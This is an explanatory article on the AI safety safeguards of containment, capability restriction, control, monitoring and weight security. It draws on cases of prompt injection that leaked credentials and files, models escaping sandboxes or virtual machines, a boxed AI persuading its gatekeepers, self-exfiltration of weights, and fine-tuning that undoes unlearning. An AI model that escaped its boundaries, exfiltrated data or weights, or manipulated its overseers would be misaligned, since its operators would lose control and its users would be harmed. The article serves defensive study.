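# Containment, capability restriction, AI control, monitoring and weight security: what each term means in AI safety

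## Five safeguards and three questions to ask of each

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and people often use the names of five of its protective measures interchangeably. Containment limits what a running AI system can reach or affect by enforcing a boundary around it. Boxing, the strictest form of containment, leaves the system only a few narrow channels to the outside. Capability restriction means making a model unable to do something dangerous, or not building or releasing a model that can. AI control means designing and testing safeguards so that they hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. Runtime monitoring means observing a system's actions, outputs or reasoning while it runs, so that a person or an automated system can respond. Weight security prevents people, or the model itself, from copying or altering the files that make up a trained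 model without permission. An organisation may well want all five, but they do different jobs, as a single example can show.

### A payroll program in need of repair

Suppose a company's payroll program has started miscalculating overtime, and the company assigns an AI agent to fix it. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act. This one can read and change the program's code, run it, search the staff files and send messages to the payroll office. It works inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where a program can reach the rest of the machine or the network only through the few routes the company has opened. The company also built the model and keeps it on its own servers. Most companies would rent a model and leave its security to the developer, but this arrangement lets one example cover every danger.

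The repair can go wrong in at least five ways:

1. The agent deletes the wrong files, having taken last year's tax records for the leavings of an old test.
2. The agent obeys an instruction that an outsider planted in a document, and sends the salary list to a stranger.
3. An employee asks the agent for malware, software made to damage or break into computers, and the agent writes it.
4. The agent works against its owners on purpose, and hides a flaw in the code that it was supposed to mend.
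5. A thief copies the model and runs it somewhere else.

Nobody intended to harm the tax records, and a backup and a trial run on copied data would probably have saved them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates mistakes from misuse and misalignment because standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary. These precautions are less reassuring against an adversary, who can look for a case that nobody tested. The paper also has a category for structural risks, harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems, which a single payroll job is too small to illustrate.

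The planted instruction is an example of prompt injection, in which someone manipulates an agent through instructions hidden in material that it reads. The attack is possible because an agent receives both its orders and its reading material as text and can mistake one for the other. Attackers' success rates fell during 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, still includes defences against prompt injection among its priorities. How much damage an injected instruction can do depends heavily on what else the agent can read and do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on the Kubernetes platform, draws on an observation, popularised by Simon Willison and turned into a rule by Meta,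 that serious harm typically requires three conditions in the same session. The agent must read material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and be able to send something out or change something. The payroll agent meets all three conditions. If the company kept outsiders' documents away from it, gave it invented salaries to work with, or blocked its outgoing messages, a successful injection would achieve much less.

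An agent that sabotages the code on purpose is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds in its glossary that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. It matters whose intentions count when the employee asks for malware, because the employee and the company want opposite things and the agent cannot be aligned with both. The deleted tax records do not by themselves show that the agent is misaligned, since a blunder, a planted instruction or deliberate sabotage could each have caused the deletion.

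The thief needs the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model. The stolen copy runs outside the company's sandbox and monitoring, so most of the precautions around the original no longer apply to it.

The list of five mishaps is a rough threat model, that is, a statement of who or what might cause harm, by what means and with what abilities. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) gives a stricter version and writes each threat as a record with six entries:

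τ = (α, π, B, X, Y, V)

α is the actor, with its goal, knowledge and capability; π is the path it takes; B is the boundary it violates; X is the component it targets; Y is the impact; and V records the control against the threat, the evidence that the control works and the risk that remains. In the planted instruction example, α might be an outsider who wants the salary list and can send the company documents but cannot log in. π runs through a document that the agent reads, B is the rule that salary data stay inside the company, X is the payroll database and Y is the leak. V might include an egress control, which is a rule enforced outside the program that limits what data may leave an environment and where they may go. V should also include the results of testing that control, so the entry is incomplete if the company has installed a filter but never tested it.

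Threat models differ most in what they leave out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents that act on a company's systems of record, the databases that the business treats as authoritative, such as payroll. The paper sets aside whether the model is aligned and whether someone can talk it into producing forbidden text. It covers what happens once an agent has the authority to call tools and change records. That is a sensible scope for protecting a payroll database, since deleted records are gone whatever the motive was, but it excludes the employee who wants malware.

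### Whose action, whose trust, what failure

Three questions help show the differences between the safeguards. Whose actions does the safeguard protect against? Whom or what must its users trust for it to work? What event counts as its failure?

Here, a "trusted" person or component is one we assume will not work against the safeguard. If that assumption is false, the safeguard can fail without an outside attack, so having many trusted parts does not make a safeguard better.

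An old problem in computer security illustrates all three questions. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", and gives it confidential data. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence. If it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign of it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. The action to guard against is the service's, and failure is a leak, even if the service otherwise does its work perfectly. Lampson expected some programs to stop working under confinement, and that does not count as a failure of confinement.

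Lampson found the question of trust harder. His simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program. He thought this sufficient but quite impractical, because it would also forbid requests to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that shares the machine among programs. Even innocent-looking requests to it can carry information. He therefore relaxed the rule to let a confined program call another that is either confined or trusted. Since nobody can confine the supervisor, the customer has to trust it. To deserve that trust, Lampson argued, it would have to block three kinds of channel: storage that an outside program can read later; legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the service; and covert channels, which are not meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to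 find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Enforcement could also take substantial resources, and a customer willing to tolerate some leakage might accept a limit on its rate instead.

Most of this carries over to the payroll office, with the agent in place of the service and the sandbox software in place of the supervisor. But Lampson's customer worried about data getting out, whereas the company also has to worry about what the agent can change. Lampson also remarks that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program, so containing the payroll agent doesn't make it less capable. Capability restriction, by contrast, changes what the model can do or keeps it from being used for the job.

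The table puts the three questions to each of the five safeguards. The detailed case for each comes in the five sections that follow.

| Safeguard | Whose action? | Who or what must be trusted? | What counts as failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | The running system's, whatever its motive | The boundary and those who configure it | The system reaches something outside |
| Capability restriction | The model's, or that of anyone using it | Tests for the dangerous ability | The model can do the dangerous thing after all |
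| AI control | A model's that is trying to cause harm | Human reviewers, weaker models, the tests | A hostile model gets past the safeguards, even in a test |
| Runtime monitoring | The running system's or its user's | The monitor and whoever responds | Harm goes unnoticed, or the response comes too late |
| Weight security | A thief's, an insider's or the model's own | Staff and machines with access | An unauthorised copy or change of the weights |

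Containment does little about the malware, because the agent delivers the code in its reply to an employee, a channel the company opened on purpose. Removing the model's ability to write working malware would stop the employee, and a monitor that reads outputs might too. Even a flawless sandbox around the agent won't stop the thief if the weights are stored unprotected on another server.

AI control is hard to separate from the other rows because it is built largely from the same parts. The company might use the same sandbox and monitor whether or not it suspected the agent of anything. AI control adds the assumption that the agent is hostile and the duty to test the whole arrangement under that assumption. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly requires every one of its controls to hold even when an adversary fully controls the agent. That adversary can be an outsider who has hijacked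 the agent by prompt injection, whereas researchers in AI control have the model itself in mind. A boundary strong enough for one of these cases may be strong enough for the other, but a company that has tested only against hijackers has not shown that its boundary would hold against a hostile model, which may know things about its surroundings that an outsider does not.

One event can also be a failure in several rows. If the payroll agent copied its own weights out of the company's systems (self-exfiltration), both weight security and containment would have failed. If it did so to escape its owners, AI control would have failed too. Anyone who counts incidents by safeguard has to decide beforehand whether to count such an event as one failure or three.

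A more serious objection is that harm can occur without any safeguard failing as the table defines it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally and already has weight security, monitoring, human review and some sandboxing. They argue that hazards can arise from interactions between these parts even when each works as designed. For example, reviewers may come to rely on the agent, and rules may loosen through small steps that each looked harmless. They also found that public documents describe fairly well how access rules and sandboxes are enforced, but do not specify who writes the policies being enforced. The objection seems right, and the three questions do not answer it. They help establish which boundary or assumption failed after something has gone wrong,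 but they are poorly suited to noticing slow decay across all five safeguards at once. The second finding does bear on the table, because whoever writes the rules for the payroll agent's sandbox should be counted among the people the company is trusting.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

The best-known earlier division comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how a developer could get an AI far more intelligent than people to fulfil the developer's wishes. He thought watching the AI's behaviour would not be enough to ensure this, and he divided the remaining methods into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom held that either kind of method would have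 to be in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* lists four main methods of capability control and their difficulties. Boxing minimises the AI's contact with the outside world, but an AI with no contact is useless. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. Stunting limits the AI's abilities or information, but it is hard to limit an AI enough to make it safe and still keep it useful. Tripwires test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a set limit.

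Three of the safeguards in the table are thus related to methods under a single heading: boxing is a form of containment, stunting is a form of capability restriction, and tripwires resemble runtime monitoring with an automatic response. Bostrom's division separates all three from attempts to give a system better aims, but is less helpful for telling them apart. Weight security has no place among the four methods, which address the AI's own conduct and do not cover theft. The guide also raises the concern that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only hold off a superintelligence until someone less careful builds one without them. It responds that a constrained AI might still be nearly as useful as one that shares its owners' goals, or might help to bring about a more stable situation. It also points to Paul Christiano's scheme for safely getting some kinds of work out of an unfriendly AI,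 which is close to what researchers now call AI control.

The vocabulary has still not settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "control" as the heading for a range of tools for managing a finished system, including monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which would cover almost everything in the table. Its glossary has an entry for sandboxing but none for containment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "containment" for the steps taken after a monitor has detected trouble: freezing a suspect part of the agent's state, pausing its outside calls, and handing the case to a person. By that definition, the payroll agent's sandbox would not count as containment, because it is in place from the start. Such choices can affect what people measure.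 *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites research in which the definition of "AI research" affected which country appeared to be ahead in it, and the disputed figures for investment in containment could vary with the definition in the same way.

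## Containment: keeping an AI system inside a boundary

The main argument for containment is that a company can use it without first knowing why an agent might cause harm. If a sandbox keeps a payroll agent from reaching last year's tax records, the agent cannot delete them, whether by mistake, because it obeyed a planted instruction, or because it is working against its owners.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood. The possible damage, or "blast radius", grows as agents become more capable and people give them more access. A boundary limits that damage, whereas training and filters only make failures rarer. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection succeeded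 against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in about 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. If a password never enters the sandbox, an attacker can't extract it from there, however many attempts they make.

Containment matters even when the agent isn't hostile. Anthropic has seen Claude models get out of a sandbox because doing so helped them finish a task. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) had described a similar hypothetical case, in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, is trained to get high scores in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have used bugs in such games to run their own code and reach otherwise impossible scores. To raise its score, a capable enough system might find the same bugs and then look for flaws in the computer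 running the game. Its makers would want to test it before trusting it, but they may not be able to find out whether testing is safe without running unsafe tests. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that would hold even if nobody understood the system inside it.

### The layers of a boundary

The lightest layer is the process sandbox. The payroll agent runs as an ordinary program, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks its access to any file or connection outside a set list. The kernel is the modern counterpart of Lampson's supervisor. This sandbox adds little overhead, but the agent shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can give the agent access to the whole machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) puts containers in the same class, because a container gives a program its own view of the files and the network but normally leaves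 it on the shared kernel.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that took over this kernel would control only the simulation. To reach the real machine, it would still have to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation. A microVM is a virtual machine with most features removed, which leaves fewer places for flaws.

Virtual machines on one computer share a processor, and a program in one can sometimes infer what the others are doing from traces they leave there. Running them on separate hardware ends that sharing. An air gap goes further and cuts the machine's network connections to the outside world.

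An air gap does not isolate a system completely. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers may add connections to get around technical problems, and that a computer's radio emissions vary with what it computes. They also wanted a container to do several things that an air gap does not help with, such as protecting the logs, which a model might falsify, restoring the hardware to a clean state after each test, and keeping one test from communicating with another. They proposed layering several different mechanisms so that one flaw would not defeat them all.

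Egress controls and the handling of credentials govern what passes through the openings that remain. An egress control might let the payroll agent send messages only to the payroll office. Credentials are the passwords and keys used to prove identity to other systems. If a separate program holds them and attaches them only to approved requests, the agent can use the payroll database without having the key. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, treat this as a second line of defence, because an agent that reached the network without passing Airlock's checks would still not have the user's credentials.

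Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. One is between the agent and its host computer, and it protects the host's files. The other is between the agent and every other machine, and it keeps data inside the sandbox from leaking and protects outsiders from the agent. A strong virtual machine with unrestricted internet access protects the host well but does little to prevent leaks or protect outsiders.

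In its scheme for testing agents, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds the tools the model may use as a third dimension to these two. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot overwrite it. This limits the model's reach, but the model can still write the forbidden command and could use it if someone gave it the right tool, so tool limits belong with containment rather than capability restriction. They also have to cover every tool. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares a system that runs individual tools in sandboxes with one that encloses the whole agent, and warns that protection is incomplete if the agent can call a helper outside the sandbox.

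### Boxing and the people who read the answers

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing. In the strict case, a boxed system might have only a screen for questions and answers, but this raises its own problem because somebody has to read the output.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. An Oracle could pursue a goal through its answers, by persuading a reader to release it or by recommending a plan with a hidden consequence. Armstrong and O'Rorke pointed out in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that a perfect box does not help with this, because the answers still affect the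 world. They proposed one Oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, and another that can transmit very little information.

The best-known evidence that people are a weak point in containment comes from role play. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in conversation with people who played its gatekeepers. He persuaded some of them to let him out even though they had money at stake, and others later repeated the result. These informal games, which had few players, show that a person can persuade a gatekeeper. They are little evidence of how often trained staff working under rules would be persuaded, or of what a machine more persuasive than Yudkowsky could do.

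One remedy is to limit the system's communication so tightly that it can't persuade anyone. For example, it might answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions, in an order that someone shuffles before anyone sees the answers. Babcock and colleagues class this as "heavy" containment because it makes the system much less useful. Another remedy is to keep the system ignorant of the people around it. They note that this conflicts with value learning, the attempt to teach an AI what people care about, because information about people's preferences is also useful for manipulating them.

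Others have concluded that boxing cannot work at all. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general consensus that nobody could keep a powerful AI confined. It cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". The claim that it would be pointless seems the stronger of the two, since people could learn nothing from a system that let no information out.

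The same work cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The argument resembles Alan Turing's halting problem. If a harmful act is added to the end of any program, a procedure that could always predict the harm could also predict whether the program finishes, and no general procedure can do that. The proof covers arbitrary programs and leaves open whether someone could show that a particular program is harmless. Blocking all outgoing connections doesn't require predicting harm, but the people reading the system's answers do have to predict it, so the result matters more for them than for the boundary itself.

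### Anthropic's three boundaries

Commercial products cannot be nearly this strict. Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products, and chose each boundary partly by how well the typical user could oversee the agent.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers. Claude cannot reach the user's computer, so little can go wrong for the user, but it also has no lasting workspace because its files last only for the session. Much of the security work went into protecting Anthropic's own systems and keeping customers' sessions separate.

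Claude Code, a programming tool, runs on the user's computer. Its process sandbox lets Claude read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network connections by default. Most users are programmers, who can usually judge whether to approve a request to go beyond those limits, but Anthropic found that frequent approval prompts made them less attentive.

Claude Cowork is for office work, and its users often cannot read the commands an agent proposes to run, so Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine. Claude sees the folder the user selected and a settings folder, while the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The user can make the selected folder read-only, or let Claude write to it but not delete anything.

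At first the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop, the part that talks to the user and decides what to do next, outside it because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed at startup. Code the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine, which controls which files and addresses that code can reach, so Anthropic judges the effect on security minimal. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers outside the virtual machine, and now relies on administrators to decide which ones to allow.

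### Crossing the boundary, or using an opening in it

In a February 2026 test, a member of Anthropic's staff tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking task that included sending the employee's credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise used only one prompt, so this figure is not a general rate for such attacks. Many defences inside the model compare an agent's actions with what the user wants, but here the user had asked for the action. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing message.

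An outsider reported the other case, which involved Claude Cowork. The product has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list of approved destinations. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The egress control allowed the upload because the address was on the list. The sandbox worked as designed, but the design relied on the false assumption that an approved address meant an approved recipient. Anthropic now has a control inside the virtual machine that lets through only requests carrying the session's own token, so requests on behalf of another account fail.

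Because of this leak, we need to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a crossing, the agent reaches something the rules put off limits because the software or hardware enforcing them has a flaw, and the remedy is to repair it. In harm through a permitted opening, the agent does damage while staying within the rules, so someone has to change the rules. An engineer who tests a sandbox only by trying to break out of it will not find the second kind of failure, and a better hypervisor will not prevent it. Abdollahi and colleagues state that Airlock's guarantees do not cover the misuse of remote services that the user has authorised.

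Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there. A payroll agent allowed to contact an email provider, for example, might be able to write to the payroll office, a competitor or a newspaper. A narrower rule could specify the recipient, the kind of message and perhaps its maximum size. But an instruction that stayed within those limits could still do some harm, for example by having the agent send the payroll office false figures.

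### The people and parts that a boundary relies on

Containing an untrusted agent still requires trusting other people and components. Abdollahi and colleagues list these for Airlock, which runs the agent in one protected virtual machine and the program that checks its requests in another. They trust the hardware, the firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and everything in the checking machine, and they trust the user to choose sensible rules. They do not trust the agent, the kernel it runs on or the computer's main operating system.

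Anthropic's experience suggests that the newest parts of a containment system need the closest scrutiny. As of May 2026, the widely used components in its products had held, while software that the company had written around them had failed. One such part was the control that allowed the Cowork upload. Claude Code also had three flaws that let material from an unfamiliar project take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed these by waiting to process the material until the user had consented.

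Any person or component that can grant exceptions also belongs on the list. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that determines, for each command, whether the sandbox applies. A tired user or a persuasive planted instruction could lead that process to make a bad exception. In the original version of Cowork, no component could grant exceptions, which was safer in one respect but meant that nobody could let the agent past a limit when the work required it.

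### Ordinary virtual machines and purpose-built isolation

Anthropic's good record with standard components reflected the failures it had seen up to May 2026. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) describes a harder test a few months later, quoting a tester who set GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking abilities, to break out of a virtual machine. The tester had expected it to succeed, and had no doubt left after seeing how often and by what means it escaped. The conclusion was that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain such an agent because its attack surface is too large. Even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display adds to it.

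The finding applies less clearly to stripped-down virtual machines. A reader's comment beneath Schneier's post quotes another passage from the tester's report, about a trial with Firecracker, a microVM that Amazon's cloud service uses to run customers' code. The model froze the machine but did not escape, though the tester acknowledged that it might have with more time. The evidence therefore counts against relying on ordinary virtual machines alone to contain a model skilled in hacking. It does not show that virtualisation in general cannot work, and it is of little use for judging the risk from a weaker model that makes an occasional mistake.

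*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware and software designed to isolate a malicious AI. In an ordinary virtual machine, the contained program and the hypervisor can take turns on the same processor. Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores, and the model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network or a storage device, the model must write a request to shared memory, which the hypervisor can carry out or refuse. The hypervisor can also pause the model, inspect its memory and switch it off.

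Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The least strict lets the model communicate under the normal restrictions, while stricter levels include closing all its channels and physically disconnecting the power and network cables. At the last level, the operators destroy the installation, for example by fire or flood. Any three of seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, so a model that had won over one or two of them would gain little. Mickens and colleagues call the administrators "partially trusted". The design also relies on a detector to raise the alarm when the model misbehaves, but the researchers leave open most of how that detector would work. Guillotine would need special hardware, and they want regulators to require the system for potentially dangerous models.

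Airlock is less drastic than Guillotine and closer to use, since Guillotine has no prototype. Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype of Airlock on a small development board. File operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more, a loss they expect to matter little for typical agent tasks. They measured whether the system works and how fast it runs, but not how well it would hold against the model that escaped the virtual machine. Both proposals make it harder in principle to cross the boundary, but neither has yet been put through the kind of test that ordinary virtual machines have now failed.

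### The cost of being useful

The old objection to boxing, that a system without openings is useless, applies even to a boundary that nobody can cross. Every permission the payroll agent needs for its job also gives it a way to cause harm. Competition adds pressure to grant more permissions, since an agent with live data and broad access will often outperform a confined one.

People also avoid boundaries that get in their way. In an informal online survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample was small and included many people from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, so the percentage is only weak evidence. Babcock and colleagues had already worried in 2017 that a researcher might put up with an awkward container for a while and then break something essential to get around it.

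The objection is strongest for jobs that consist of dealing with the outside world. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has to contact them. A mathematical assistant needs much less, perhaps a problem, some reference works and a way to return a proof. A separate program can check the proof, so nobody has to rely on the assistant to persuade them that it is correct. Drug design falls in between, because the system would need a lot of information about chemistry and biology but might not need a live connection to anything. People would still have to test whatever it suggested.

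Babcock and colleagues gave a more modest reply. They wanted containment so that researchers could study a system and correct its faults before relying on it, while the system does not yet have to do all the work its owners want from it. They did not regard it as a permanent answer to AI safety. They thought researchers would accept burdens in proportion to the danger they saw, from light measures for ordinary experiments to noticeable losses of speed or convenience once a system approached human ability. They expected even responsible developers to refuse the heaviest measures under competition, which would leave the strictest boxes unused in the situation they were designed for.

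## Capability restriction: removing or withholding a dangerous ability

Capability restriction is meant to work wherever the model runs, while a boundary protects people only as long as the model stays behind it. If the model behind the payroll agent had never learned to write working malware, the employee who asked for some would get nothing useful, however they phrased the request. Neither would an outsider who planted the request in a document, or a thief who ran a stolen copy with no safeguards. This protection doesn't depend on the model refusing the request or on anyone monitoring it.

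The argument holds only if the model truly cannot do the dangerous task, and much of the research since 2025 has tested how close developers can come to ensuring that.

### Does the limit travel with the weights?

One way capability restriction differs from containment is that it still applies when somebody copies the weights. If the original model lacks some piece of knowledge, the copy lacks it too. The model's sandbox, egress controls and tool permissions aren't copied with the weights, because they are part of the company's computer systems, and neither are filters that screen a chat service's questions and answers.

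Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, is neither containment nor capability restriction. Unlike containment, it changes the model's weights, so a copy of the model inherits the habit of refusing. But the copy also keeps the underlying knowledge, and someone who holds it can fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) until it stops refusing. Anthropic describes all its defences inside the model as shaping what an agent tends to do without changing what it could do.

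So the test needs a follow-up question about how much work it takes to undo the limit once it has travelled. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards of this kind within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the weights. Missing knowledge should take much longer to restore, since someone would have to teach it to the model from scratch.

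### Leaving the material out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. O'Brien and colleagues first used a program to search every document for terms common in papers on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a second look. A small language model then read the rest to separate documents on the dangerous subject from those that only shared its vocabulary. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training required. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search flagged, about 8–9% of the total.

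The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, and no better than chance on one kind of test of the missing biology. When the researchers tried to restore that knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke those later safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

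In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless article can contain a dangerous paragraph. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they filtered out medical content as a stand-in. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the leading commercial models are far larger. The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, so developers can use both filtering and refusal training.

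Sorting the text correctly is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Their method tolerates labelling mistakes better. They reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and let text labelled as dangerous change only that part. What the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text tends to end up there too. After training, they set the weights in the reserved part to zero.

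Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million, one trained on weakly filtered data needed 85 million, and one that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million.

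*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, in experiments on models with up to 5 billion parameters. A company could give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. If the company deletes the module before handing over the model, the recipient's copy lacks that knowledge. But if it keeps every module on its servers and switches them on or off for each user, a thief who copies the full set of weights gets all the modules.

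Filtering can be cheap to reverse, at least in protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. As in the work on language, filtering had a greater effect on larger models and hardly affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost ability, using no more than about $80 of computing even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

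Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier safeguards withstood, but only a small fraction of what a determined group could run. The estimate applies only to a group that already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Those requirements are the main obstacles, and they will stop an amateur more often than a well-staffed laboratory. Filtering therefore seems to protect well against casual misuse of a freely downloadable model, but poorly against a capable thief.

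### Removing an ability after training

Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result without training a new model. The developer collects some text the model should forget and some it should retain. One well-known method, RMU, then adjusts the weights to scramble the model's internal response to the first set while leaving its response to the second nearly unchanged. This takes far less compute than training a new model, but the ability comes back more easily. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to regain its medical ability after token filtering as after RMU.

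The likely reason is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods, including its own, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and none withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. With the two older methods, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored the model's original score on hazardous biology. Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the model that material in 200 steps, so the knowledge must still have been there.

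Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model that knew the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. Even in this idealised case, a few steps of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. When a network with random weights learned to imitate an unlearned model instead, it picked up the wanted abilities without the unwanted ones. Developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones anyway, a process called distillation, and Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning first. This makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but it requires another round of training.

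Newer methods may do better. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets the less prominent parts of a model's internal activity, and under a demanding test it held up several times better than the strongest alternative the paper compared it with. The experiments in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also suggest that an attacker recovers much less without the original forgotten examples. That is hard to reconcile with the result from ten unrelated examples, unless the outcome depends heavily on the method and on what the model was supposed to forget. Unlearning might still work, but it isn't yet safe to assume that an unlearned ability is gone.

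A company that keeps its model's weights private can let customers fine-tune the model through its own service, then reapply the unlearning after each session. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* proposes this repair, which takes little compute. The safeguard works only as long as no one else has the weights.

### Trusting an absence

Capability restriction depends on reliable tests for the dangerous ability, because it fails if the ability was never removed as well as if it returns. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their main biology benchmark, which has four options per question. Because this flaw can make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The opposite error is more dangerous, since a model may fail a test of something it could do with a little more prompting.

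Fine-tuning can test a capability restriction as well as attack it. If a small amount of relevant training quickly restores the ability, the model probably had it all along. But passing the test shows only that the restriction withstands the amount of training the testers tried. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to restore some of the ability even in a filtered model. Averages can also mislead. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' tests, most of the performance loss came from a single family of viruses, and the filter had little effect on several others. These experiments also use stand-ins, such as medical exams and factual questions, that don't directly measure the ability to build a weapon.

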